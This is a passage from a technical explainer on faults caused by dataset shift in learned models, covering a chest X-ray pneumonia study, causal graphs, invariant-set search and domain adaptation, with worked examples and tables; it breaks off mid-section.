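# Identifying and preventing faults in learned systems with invariant checks and domain adaptation

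## How changing data cause faults, and what an invariant is

Developers fit a machine-learning model to past examples, measure its accuracy on further examples from the same source, and then use it on new cases. The measured accuracy reliably predicts performance only while the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. That distribution often changes, for example when a hospital buys another scanner, its patients get older, or doctors revise a guideline. Two families of methods deal with the resulting faults. One builds models on relationships that stay the same wherever the data come from. The other checks data, outputs and training runs against properties that should always hold. The word "invariant" refers to those relationships in the first family and to those properties in the second.

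*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports an early and well-measured case of the problem in chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues trained neural networks on images from two American hospital systems, the NIH Clinical Center and Mount Sinai, and used a third, the Indiana University network, only for testing. They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

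| Trained on | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC at other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

The AUC was significantly lower at the outside hospital in three of the five comparisons. The two single-hospital models did not do significantly worse at Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to rule out a real drop.

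In the table, the model scores 0.931 on the mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% of which showed it, than in the NIH images, where the figure was 1.2%. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, already scores 0.861 on the mixture. The hospital is also easy to recognise. A separate network identified it correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture, though most regions of an image were enough on their own.

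Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation. They drew training sets in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia and varied only the split of cases between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was the same at both, the model scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 at Indiana. The shortcut raised the score a developer would normally check, but the gain did not carry over to the new hospital.

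Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, later trained a network of the same type on NIH images and found that it still ranked images fairly well at other hospitals. Averaged over the findings that each pair of sites shared, the AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the labels were probably cleaner. But the threshold, the score above which the model flags an image, did not carry over to Stanford, where the share of oedema cases it flagged fell from 0.424 to 0.008. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the opposite error, in which models still caught most cases at a new site but raised many more false alarms. Zech and colleagues could not have seen either effect, because they reset the threshold on each test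 set to catch 95% of cases.

### Environments, faults and kinds of shift

An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one year. The target, Y, is the quantity the model predicts. A fault is a defect in the model, or a mismatch with its data, that can produce wrong outputs, and a failure is the wrong output itself. This distinction comes from the engineering of dependable computers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) adds that a fault may be dormant for a long time before something activates it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that standards bodies do not use these words consistently. The pneumonia model's reliance on hospital markers was a fault from the day training ended, but a test on NIH and Mount Sinai images could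 only make that reliance look like skill at detecting pneumonia.

Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the system receives in use. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) classifies the basic kinds by which part of the joint distribution changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes, but P(Y | inputs), the distribution of the target given the inputs, stays the same. For example, a model trained on younger patients may be used on older ones, but two patients with identical records still carry the same risk. In label shift, the distribution of the target, P(Y), changes, but P(inputs | Y) stays the same, as when a disease is more common at one hospital than another but produces the same symptoms at both. In concept shift, P(Y | inputs) changes, as when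 a new treatment protocol changes the outcome for patients with the same findings.

Policy shift comes from the people whose decisions generate the data. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, give the example of doctors who prescribe beta blockers to smokers at rates that differ between hospitals. If the records omit smoking, a prescription is a partial proxy for it, and how good a proxy depends on the hospital's prescribing habits. A policy can also affect what gets recorded. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) examines the case where doctors change what they measure and when. The patients and their diseases stay the same, but the recorded inputs and their relation to the outcome both change, so a policy shift can look like covariate shift and concept shift at once.

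These names are not used consistently. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020), for instance, uses "label shift" for a change in P(Y | inputs). The formula is a safer guide than the name, because different shifts need different remedies. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a correction designed for label shift may drastically degrade a model's calibration when the real cause is covariate shift. Shifts also tend to occur together. Butler and colleagues think this is the normal case in healthcare, and it happened in the pneumonia study. Mount Sinai's images came mostly from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while Indiana's came from outpatients. The labelling also differed, because Mount Sinai's images were labelled positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a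 possibility.

### Two meanings of "invariant"

In software engineering, an invariant is a property that holds whenever a program reaches a certain point. *Invalidator* (2023), a paper on checking automatic bug fixes, gives the examples x ≥ |y| and "A and B have the same size". Programmers can write invariants by hand or infer them from runs of the program. Daikon, the best-known tool for inferring them, fills in a fixed library of templates with the program's variables and discards every candidate that the observed runs contradict.

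The surviving candidates hold for the observed runs but may not hold in general. In *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026) inspected a sample by hand and found that 76% of Daikon's invariants did not hold in general. The figure was 18% for their own tool, which has a language model propose the candidates after seeing the source code. Inferring rules for data from past data carries the same risk, because a rule may be true only of the sample and then raise alarms over good records.

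Such a property becomes a checkable invariant when violating it raises an alarm. In a learned model, an invariant may concern the incoming data (no patient is 300 years old), the outputs (the probabilities of mutually exclusive diagnoses add up to 1) or the training run (the loss is a finite number).

Statisticians apply the word to distributions instead. An invariant conditional is a distribution of the target given some inputs that is the same in every environment considered. If S is the set of inputs and P₁ and P₂ are the distributions in any two of the environments, then

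P₁(Y | S = s) = P₂(Y | S = s) for every value s.

S is then an invariant set. Under pure covariate shift, the full set of inputs is invariant. Under other shifts, perhaps only a smaller set is, or none. Subbaswamy (2022) observes in *A Causal Graphical Framework for Understanding Stability to Dataset Shifts* that many methods look for invariant distributions, but they are hard to compare because they consider different types of shift and use separate frameworks.

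A checkable invariant can identify faults while the model is in use, because testing it usually doesn't require knowing Y. A program can check a single record or batch and, if the check fails, hold back the output or call a person, but this does not fix the model. An invariant conditional is hard to use for detecting faults, because nobody can tell from one X-ray whether P(Y | S) still holds. That takes many cases with known outcomes from the new environment, which the developer usually lacks. The invariant conditional instead helps prevent faults during training. A developer who knows an invariant set can train the model to predict from that set alone, so the model never learns the dependence that would cause failures after a later shift.

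A simple check on the data and a model built on an invariant conditional can each miss problems that the other handles. A check on image size and brightness would probably have passed every Indiana X-ray, because nothing was wrong with the images. Mount Sinai's emergency department, however, stored its X-rays with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. A simple check would detect the inversion, but the model might fail on such an image like any other.

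A check's result must also be related to whether the model's output is correct. One possible check uses heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced an output, to test whether the influence lies on the chest. Chapagai and colleagues measured how well this check separates right flags from wrong ones, again with 0.5 as chance. For their convolutional network, it scored 0.484 at NIH and 0.618 in Hanoi. The distance between the model's score and the threshold scored higher at both, with 0.646 at NIH and 0.685 in Hanoi. Adding the heat map to a detector based on the model's confidence and fitted at NIH did not raise its score by more than 0.011 at any hospital.

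### Prevention, identification and maintenance

Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, take over a division of labour from reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps bridges and power plants working. Prevention makes failures less likely before the model goes into use. Identification detects failures, and their causes, when they occur. For a model in use, Saria and Subbaswamy suggest judging each output separately, by asking whether the new case lies close to the training data and whether the model was accurate on the training cases nearest to it. Maintenance repairs what has gone wrong, and they regarded it as largely an open problem: how does one know that a model needs an update, and how does one update it without losing what it had learned? (They also cite the pneumonia study for a model that did significantly worse at two other hospital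 networks. That is stronger than the results at Indiana allow.)

Saria and Subbaswamy distinguish two approaches to preventing faults from dataset shift. Reactive methods use data from the new environment, mostly unlabelled, to fit the model to it. Proactive methods protect the model in advance against shifts that the developer expects. Saria and Subbaswamy argue for the proactive approach because a developer can't collect data from every future environment, and some of those environments don't exist yet. However, this approach requires someone to specify beforehand what may change. When data from the new environment are available, ignoring them seems wasteful.

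Two machine learning terms nearly match this distinction. Domain adaptation fits a model to a new environment using some data from that environment, so it is reactive. Domain generalisation trains a model for environments from which no data are available. Researchers simulate this by leaving one site out of training. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trained a network on unlabelled X-rays from two of three collections and tested it on the third. Training on multiple sites in this way raised the AUC on the unseen site by about 0.095.

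### Causal graphs and a running example

In the 2019 tutorial's framework, the developer states the expected shifts in a causal graph. Each variable is a node, and an arrow A → B means that forcing A to a different value would change the distribution of B with everything else held constant. The arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a mechanism, which is its distribution given its direct causes (the variables with arrows into it).

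An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others alone. The simplest case is forcing A to the value a, written do(A = a). This differs from observing that A equals a. For example, observing that a patient has lost weight makes lung cancer more probable, but putting the patient on a diet does not. Many shifts amount to interventions. When clinicians start to order blood tests by a new rule, they replace the mechanism behind the variable "test ordered" and leave the patients' physiology unchanged.

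D-separation is the rule for reading independence off the graph. Take each path between two variables, whatever the direction of its arrows. A set S blocks the path if

- the path contains a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C whose middle variable B is in S, or
- the path contains a collider, a variable B where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), and neither B nor anything downstream of B is in S.

If S blocks every path between the two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given S. People often forget that conditioning on a collider, a common effect of two variables, can make those variables dependent. For example, two unrelated diseases can be correlated among hospital patients because either one is a reason for admission.

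The graph can include the environment as a node, E, with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism may change. If S d-separates E from Y, knowing the environment adds no information about Y once S is known, so P(Y | S) is an invariant conditional.

A model with three variables is enough to try out most of these ideas:

- X has variance 1.
- Y = X + e.
- Z = gY + n.

The noise terms e and n also have variance 1. X, e and n are independent and have mean zero. g is 1 in all the training data but may be different later. The graph is X → Y → Z, with an arrow from E into Z.

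In an example from Butler and colleagues, X is exposure to tobacco smoke, Y is the extent of lung cancer and Z is the patient's weight loss. If a new screening programme finds cancers earlier, patients will have lost less weight at diagnosis. A smaller g is one crude way to represent this change. A developer who wants to predict Y can use X, Z or both, but has to choose while all the available records come from the time when g was 1.

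## Predicting only from inputs whose relation to the target stays the same

In the smoking example, the predictor with the lowest squared error on the available records, where g is 1, is (X + Z)/2, the average of smoke exposure and weight loss. For other values of g, it misses Y by

Y − (X + Z)/2 = (1 − g)X/2 + (2 − g)e/2 − n/2.

X, e and n are independent and have variance 1, so the mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients:

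[(1 − g)² + (2 − g)² + 1] / 4 = (g² − 3g + 3) / 2.

A model that uses X alone misses Y by e. Its mean squared error is 1 whatever g is.

| g in the new data | Error of (X + Z)/2 | Error of X | Lowest possible error at that g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The full model has the lower error only for g between about 0.38 and 2.62. If earlier diagnosis halves the weight loss that goes with a given extent of cancer, the developer was right to use Z. If it removes two-thirds of the weight loss, Z does more harm than good. (A negative g is hard to imagine for weight loss, but signs can flip for other inputs. One hospital may order a scan mainly for its sickest patients, and another mainly for those well enough to travel.)

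*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2018) explains when a developer should prefer the model with fewer inputs and how to find those inputs from data.

### Three assumptions

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume the following:

- A1: for some set S of inputs, P(Y | S) is the same in all the training environments.
- A1′: P(Y | S) is also the same in the new environment.
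- A2: Y is a weighted sum of the inputs in S plus noise. The weights are the same in every environment, and so is the distribution of the noise, which is independent of the inputs in S.

In the running example, S contains only X, its weight is 1 and the noise is e.

A developer can test A1 on the training data, but not A1′, because A1′ concerns an environment from which no data has been collected yet. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call A1′ a strong assumption, but they believe no one can prove anything non-trivial about domain generalisation without an assumption of this type.

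A1′ is still weaker than covariate shift, because S doesn't have to contain all the inputs. When g changes, covariate shift fails for X and Z together but holds for X alone.

Once the developer has a suitable S, any method designed for covariate shift will work on the inputs in S. A common method gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new environment. This fails if the training data has no such cases, for example if all the training patients are 40 and the new patients are 80. A2 avoids this problem because a straight line fitted to the younger patients extends to the older ones, but the developer must also assume that the true relation is still straight at 80.

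To build the predictor, the developer combines the data from all the training environments, regresses Y on the inputs in S, and gives every other input a coefficient of zero.

### The worst-case guarantee

Suppose an opponent picks the new environment after seeing the model and may change anything except P(Y | S), including how the other inputs relate to Y. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that no predictor has a lower worst-case squared error against this opponent than the regression on S. The theorem covers linear predictors under A2, and a more general version covers all continuous functions without A2.

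The proof goes as follows.

1. Take any rival predictor f, which may use all the inputs, and any environment Q that the opponent is allowed to choose.
2. Build a new environment P from Q by making the inputs outside S independent of everything else. In a spreadsheet, this amounts to shuffling those columns among the patients.
3. The opponent may choose P too, because the shuffle does not affect Y or the inputs in S.
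4. In P, the inputs outside S are pure noise. The rival therefore can't do better there than the conditional mean of Y given S, which is what the regression on S predicts.
5. The regression on S ignores the shuffled columns, so it has the same error in P as in Q.

So for any environment in which the regression on S might be tested, there is another in which the rival predictor has at least as much error. In the running example, shuffling the Z column of the original records raises the error of (X + Z)/2 from 0.5 to 2, while the error of X stays at 1.

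The theorem doesn't tell the developer which invariant set to use, because the family of environments it covers depends on S, as Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) point out in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*. Suppose only g can change. Then the distribution of Y never changes, so the empty set is invariant too. Its predictor is the mean of Y, which ignores both inputs and has an error of 2. The theorem also applies to this predictor, which has the lowest worst-case error over all environments with the same P(Y). But that family includes environments in which X is noise, which the assumption rules out. A poor choice of invariant set therefore loses accuracy by protecting against shifts that can't happen.

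The better choice of predictor also depends on how far the environment can move. If the developer knows that g will stay between 0.5 and 2, the worst error of (X + Z)/2 is 0.875, so the full model has the lower error even in the worst case. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) studies models in which hidden variables affect both the inputs and the target. In these models, the true causal relation has the lowest worst-case error if at least one possible intervention makes the inputs independent of the hidden variables. In linear models, this is also true if interventions can vary the inputs without limit in every direction. When neither condition holds, another predictor may do better, but only by a limited amount.

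### Average error

Most developers don't face an opponent, so Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average errors. They generalise the running example by letting each environment, in training or later, draw its own g at random, with no other differences between environments. If g has mean zero, pooling's average error is at least as high as that of the regression on S. In 10,000 simulations with two training environments, the gap widened as g became more variable. The regression on S also has the same error in every environment, so a developer who knows its error at one hospital can expect the same error at the others.

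The zero mean makes things easy for the invariant predictor, because it implies that Z has no relation to Y on average. If the mean isn't zero, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues can prove the result only when the variance of g is large enough. The running example shows how large. If future values of g have mean μ and variance v, the average error of (X + Z)/2 is

(v + μ² − 3μ + 3) / 2.

When μ = 1, so that future values of g are centred on the training value, this exceeds 1 only if v exceeds 1. That means g would typically have to change by as much as its original size. For smaller changes, leaving out Z reduces accuracy on average.

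*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a classifier that tells cows from camels by body shape and background. In one environment, 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels on sand, while in another both figures are 70%. Because the relation between background and animal varies, a model restricted to an invariant set of inputs ignores the background. But the background would still help in any new environment where the figures are above 50%. Ignoring it is better only if the developer has reason to think the model may meet environments where most cows stand on sand and most camels on grass.

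### Why the causes of the target are an invariant set

So far we have taken S as given. One candidate for S from causal reasoning is the set of all direct causes of Y, also called Y's parents in the graph.

The mechanism of Y is its distribution given its direct causes, P(Y | direct causes), so intervening on other variables does not change this distribution, however much it changes the causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) prove this for linear models in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, allowing interventions on any number of variables other than Y.

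The set of inputs has to include all the direct causes of Y. Suppose smoking and asbestos both cause a disease, and the model uses only smoking. If smokers at one hospital are mostly shipyard workers exposed to asbestos, they will have a higher risk than smokers elsewhere, so P(disease | smoking) will differ between hospitals. The same happens when nobody recorded one of the causes. Indirect causes are also unsafe substitutes, because an intervention may change the steps between them and Y.

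The condition that nothing intervenes on Y also fails in many practical cases. For instance, a new treatment protocol can replace the mechanism of Y. Chest X-rays pose a further difficulty because pneumonia causes the shadow in the image, so the input is an effect of the target. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues expect that a shift in such inputs will usually change P(Y | inputs). The pneumonia rate also differed greatly between the two hospital systems that Zech and colleagues used for training. If the hospital affects that rate by any route that the inputs don't capture, the graph has an arrow directly from E to Y. No set of inputs can block that path, so no invariant set exists.

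An invariant set can include effects of the target Y, as long as their mechanisms don't change. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues give the example of predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones (*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, 2026). One symptom looks different in the two populations, and another may not. A model that uses only the causes of the cancer is safe, but if the second symptom is unaffected, adding it makes the model more accurate and just as stable.

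*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) develops this idea under the name "stable blanket". This set contains the direct causes of Y and its direct effects, except for effects that the environment acts on and anything downstream of those. It also contains the other direct causes of the included effects. The paper proves that the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the direct causes in every environment. It also proves that no predictor has a lower worst-case error if the interventions can be strong enough to remove the excluded effects' dependence on Y.

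Without such strong interventions, the stable blanket can discard a very good input. In one of their counterexamples, Y is a fair coin flip, and the environment and Y both affect an input A. Another input, B, equals Y when A is 0 and differs from Y with probability p when A is 1. The stable blanket is empty, so its predictor always gives a probability of one half, with a squared error of 0.25. Although P(Y | A, B) varies between environments, B is right most of the time in all of them, and a predictor that uses A and B has a squared error of at most p(1 − p), or 0.09 if p is 0.1.

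### Searching for an invariant set

Developers often don't know the graph. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore search for an invariant set directly, with data from at least two training environments:

1. Pick a set S of inputs and regress Y on S, using part of the data from all the environments together (40% in their simulations).
2. On the remaining data, compute the residuals, which are the differences between the true and the predicted values of Y.
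3. Test whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment. If A1 and A2 hold for S, they should.
4. If the p-value is above a threshold δ, usually 0.05, keep S and record its squared error on the remaining data.
5. Repeat for every possible S, and use the set with the lowest error among those kept.

For step 3, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues offer two tests. Levene's test, which suits Gaussian data, compares the variances of the residuals across environments. It can't detect a difference in their means. An intercept makes the residuals average zero over all the data, but they may still average above zero at one hospital and below zero at another. The second test uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures any kind of dependence between two variables, to check whether the residuals depend on the environment. If the two are independent, the residuals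 have the same distribution in every environment.

Suppose that half the records in the running example come from a hospital with g = 1 and half from one with g = 0. With plenty of data, the search would find the following:

| Inputs | Fitted predictor | Residual variance at g = 1 | Residual variance at g = 0 | Average error | Same distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
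| X | X | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Z | Z/2 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 | No |
| X and Z | (6X + 2Z)/7 | 0.61 | 1.10 | 0.86 | No |

Pooling, in the last row, has the lowest average error, but it fails the check on its residuals. Of the two sets that pass, X has the lower error, so the search returns X.

Pooling also does better than before, however, because the relation between Z and Y differed between the two hospitals, so the regression gives Z less weight. At g = −1, the new pooled model has an error of 1.92, compared with 3.5 for the model trained only at g = 1. When the training environments are varied, ordinary regression already gives less weight to an unstable input, though it doesn't remove it. This partly explains why pooling is hard to beat in such cases.

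### Prediction and causal discovery

Peters and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of test to look for the causes of Y. Their method, invariant causal prediction, also tests every set of inputs, but it returns only the inputs that appear in all the sets that pass. If the direct causes satisfy the invariance assumption and each test has a 5% error rate, there is at least a 95% probability that every input returned is a direct cause. Users don't need to know which variables the interventions affected.

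Invariant causal prediction provides this guarantee but often returns very few inputs. In the table above, the empty set and X both pass. They have no input in common, so the method returns nothing, even though X is a cause of Y. It would return X if a third hospital had a wider spread of smoke exposure, because the variance of Y would then differ between hospitals and the empty set would fail. According to Gu and colleagues, the result easily becomes the empty set when there are too few interventions.

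If the data can't show which inputs are causes, a method should return none to a scientist who wants to avoid false causal claims, but an empty result is nearly useless to someone who needs a prediction. In an example from Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, all the training environments are identical, so invariant causal prediction returns no inputs, while their own search returns all of them. Their search may well include inputs that aren't causes, and they don't present its output as a causal finding.

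### The threshold and the number of sets

The threshold δ controls how strict the search is. At δ = 0 every set passes, and the search reduces to pooling. As δ rises, fewer sets pass, and eventually none do. The algorithm then uses the set with the highest p-value.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a set of inputs is stable. With few data, the test rarely detects any difference, so it lets unstable sets through and pushes the result towards pooling. The method therefore offers less protection to developers who have little data from each hospital.

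The number of input subsets doubles with each added input. Using six environments with 4,000 examples each, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues found that a full search took 0.067 seconds for 6 inputs and 1.57 seconds for 10. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, which would take about 19 days to search at the same rate. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid a full search.

One option is to first shorten the list of inputs with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Given enough data, this doesn't rule out the best invariant set if the Lasso keeps every relevant input, because that set contains only relevant inputs.

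The other is a greedy search. It starts with the sets that contain one input and then repeatedly adds or removes a single input. If any neighbouring sets pass the test, it moves to the passing set with the lowest error. Otherwise, it moves to the set closest to passing. Greedy search took 0.04 seconds for 10 inputs and 1.21 seconds for 30, but it is not guaranteed to find the best set, or even an invariant one.

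No algorithm is likely to remove this difficulty in general. Gu and colleagues prove that merely deciding whether a non-empty invariant set with some predictive value exists is NP-hard, even with only two environments, linear models and exact knowledge of all the covariances. A fast general algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge class of other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. The result concerns the worst case, so some methods may still work on easier data. Gu and colleagues propose one that penalises each input according to how much predictions that use it vary between environments. Raising the penalty moves the model gradually from pooling to the invariant predictor. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) instead treats the selection of causal inputs as an optimisation problem in which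 some variables can take only whole-number values.

Relying on a single set of inputs is also risky, since one wrong test result can change the whole model. Stabilised regression, the method in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, instead averages predictions from models fitted to many such sets. It gives weight only to sets that are both invariant and sufficiently accurate.

### Using a few known outcomes from the new environment

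If the developer has some cases with known outcomes from the new environment, discarding the inputs outside S wastes information. In the running example, Z is as informative at g = −1 as at g = 1, provided that the model uses the correct sign. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call this setting multi-task learning and treat the inputs outside S as missing data in every environment except the new one. Expectation–maximisation then fills in the missing values with their expected values under the current estimate of the covariances, re-estimates the covariances with an allowance for the uncertainty, and repeats until the estimates settle. The model thus learns how S relates to Y from the old data and the rest from the new data. In simulations with six environments and 900 examples from each, this method usually predicted better than a regression trained on the new environment alone, and was otherwise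 only slightly worse. However, its squared error was not significantly different from that of the best competing method, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues offer no guarantees for it.

Known outcomes can also help a developer choose between candidate sets. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues find that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the best candidate and the next best. With fewer cases, no algorithm can reliably match the best candidate, even with unlimited data from the old environments. At g = 0.4 in the running example, the two models have errors of 0.98 and 1, so finding the better one would take many cases, but picking the wrong one would increase the error by only 0.02. At g = −1 the difference is 2.5, and a few patients might be enough.

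### Tests on simulated data, yeast genes and a light tunnel

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues first tested the search on simulated data with three causes of Y and three other inputs, whose relation to Y varied between environments. Each environment had 4,000 examples. With more than four training environments, the full and greedy searches both recovered an invariant set and predicted better than pooling in new environments. With more than five, the full search did about as well as a regression on the true causes. In a harder version with 15 causes and 15 other inputs, only the greedy search was feasible, and it beat the alternatives. All these data satisfied A1, A1′ and A2 by construction, so the simulations don't measure how often real data contain an invariant set.

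The yeast data are a better test of that. They give the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 samples from experiments that each deleted one known gene. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion samples as another. Peters and colleagues had already found candidate invariant sets in the same data. For example, the activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the deletion samples than in the ordinary ones, so the empty set of predictors is not invariant. Once they took the activity of YPL273W into account, they found no significant difference between the two groups of samples.

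Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene from that of the others. For each target gene, they used the Lasso to pick ten inputs. They set aside the sample in which one of those ten genes had been deleted, ran the search on the remaining samples, and predicted the target gene's activity in the sample set aside. They did this for two groups of problems.

In 39 problems, the deleted gene was a cause of the target gene's activity. A good model should keep the deleted gene as an input, because deleting a cause should change the target gene's activity roughly as the regression predicts. Pooling worked well on these problems, but predicting the average activity did not.

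In the other 269 problems, the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target gene but not a cause of it. Pooling wrongly predicted that the deletion would change the target gene. Predicting the average did comparatively well.

The invariant search predicted reasonably well in both groups, about as well as a regression for which the trustworthy inputs were specified in advance. In the non-causal problems, it also made fewer severe mistakes than pooling. For every factor Rojas-Carulla and colleagues chose, pooling's squared error exceeded the search's by that factor on more genes than the search's exceeded pooling's.

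This is good evidence that the search can remove misleading inputs from real data without anyone supplying the causal graph. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because a gene deletion is a much more drastic change than most models are exposed to, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues chose non-causal problems with strong correlations to make the task difficult.

The advantage may disappear where environments differ less. On the School data, a standard collection of pupils' exam results, the method did no better or worse than pooling. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest that the schools may not differ enough.

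Kühne and colleagues later tried stabilised regression, adapted to yes-or-no targets, on a physical tunnel with an adjustable light source and several light sensors. The task was to predict whether one infrared reading would be high or low. Using data from three training environments, the method selected the light settings and the two middle sensors as inputs. After training, a simulated opponent tried to lower the model's average prediction by interfering with the two far sensors. The method tied for the lowest error with a model given the same inputs by hand when the opponent could choose from at least a tenth of the 49 possible interventions. The model that used all the inputs did worst when the opponent had many interventions to choose from.

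A developer who relied on the device's published partial causal graph might have used only the light settings, which gave a higher error under normal conditions. In this case the search was more reliable than the graph, which tests on the data contradicted, probably because something like background light affects all the sensors at once.

### Inputs that did not vary during training

The search can remove an input only if its relation to the target varied among the training environments. Suppose the two hospitals in the running example both have g = 1. The residuals of (X + Z)/2 then have a variance of 0.5 at both, so X and Z together pass the test. The full model, which uses both inputs, also has the lowest error, so the search returns it. If g later falls to −1, the error rises to 3.5, the same as it would be without the search.

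Rojas-Carulla and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. When none of the inputs changed between the training environments, the search selected all of them. When one, two or three of the non-causal inputs changed, the search usually left those out and kept the rest.

This is the gap between A1 and A1′. Among the sets that satisfy A1, the search selects the most accurate, which tends to be the one with the most inputs. It therefore tends to keep inputs that are stable only by luck. More environments help only if they differ in the right way. Ten hospitals that all diagnose lung cancer at the same stage provide no more information about g than one does, and a single hospital with an early screening programme would provide more than all ten.

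The search does not help the developer in the running example, because all the records come from the time when g was 1. The reason to leave out Z has to come from outside the data, for instance from a doctor who knows that screening changes how much weight patients have lost by the time of diagnosis.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest the more cautious option of reporting the predictions from every set that passes, instead of choosing one set. When g has always been 1, all four sets pass. For a patient with X = 2 and Z = −1, their predictions are 0, 2, −0.67 and 0.5. That range accurately reflects what the developer doesn't know, but a doctor could hardly act on it.

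*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) picks a set of inputs for each new environment instead of using one fixed set. Its method trains a predictor on each of many sets and learns from the training environments how each predictor's error depends on the distribution of the inputs. It then uses the inputs in a new environment to decide which set to use there. This could work well in the running example, where the covariance of X and Z equals g. We could tell from a new hospital's records whether g lies between 0.38 and 2.62 before knowing any outcomes. But the method could learn to use that covariance only if g varied across the training environments.

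## Using unlabelled data from the new environment

A hospital about to adopt a model usually has records of its own patients, even if it doesn't yet know how their illnesses turned out. These unlabelled data show how the inputs have changed, though they can't show directly whether the relation between the inputs and the target has changed. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, combine the unlabelled data with the old data to find inputs that are safe to use.

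In the problem Magliacane and colleagues study, the developer has complete data from one or more old environments and must predict Y in a new environment, where every variable except Y is observed. The developer doesn't know the causal graph or which variables the change of environment affects, and some common causes may be hidden. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues would assume that a set of inputs that is invariant across the old environments stays invariant in the new one (their A1′). Magliacane and colleagues instead try to prove this for a particular set.

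### An example with three blood measurements

Their first example concerns three blood measurements in mice. The arrows between them run as in the smoking example, so we can again call them X → Y → Z. The old data come from untreated mice, and the new data come from mice given a drug that acts on X and Z but not directly on Y. Nobody has measured Y in the treated mice. Z follows Y with much less noise than Y follows X, so any method that selects inputs by how accurately they predict Y on the old data will keep Z.

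Suppose that Y is X plus noise of variance 1, and Z is Y plus noise of variance 0.01. In untreated mice, using Z as the prediction of Y gives a mean squared error of 0.01, and using X gives 1. If the drug adds 5 to Z, the error of Z rises to 25.01. The error of X stays at 1 even if the drug also changes X, because Y is still X plus the same noise. Z therefore predicts Y better than X does in untreated mice but worse in treated mice, and more data from untreated mice would not help.

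### Transfer bias and incomplete-information bias

Let A be the set of inputs that the model uses. Write f⁰(A) for the best predictor of Y from A in the old environments, f¹(A) for the best predictor from A in the new environment, and f¹(all) for the best predictor from all inputs in the new environment. The model uses f⁰(A), so its total bias is

f¹(all) − f⁰(A) = [f¹(A) − f⁰(A)] + [f¹(all) − f¹(A)].

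The first bracket is the transfer bias, which comes from applying the old relation between A and Y to the new data. The second is the incomplete-information bias, which comes from ignoring the other inputs.

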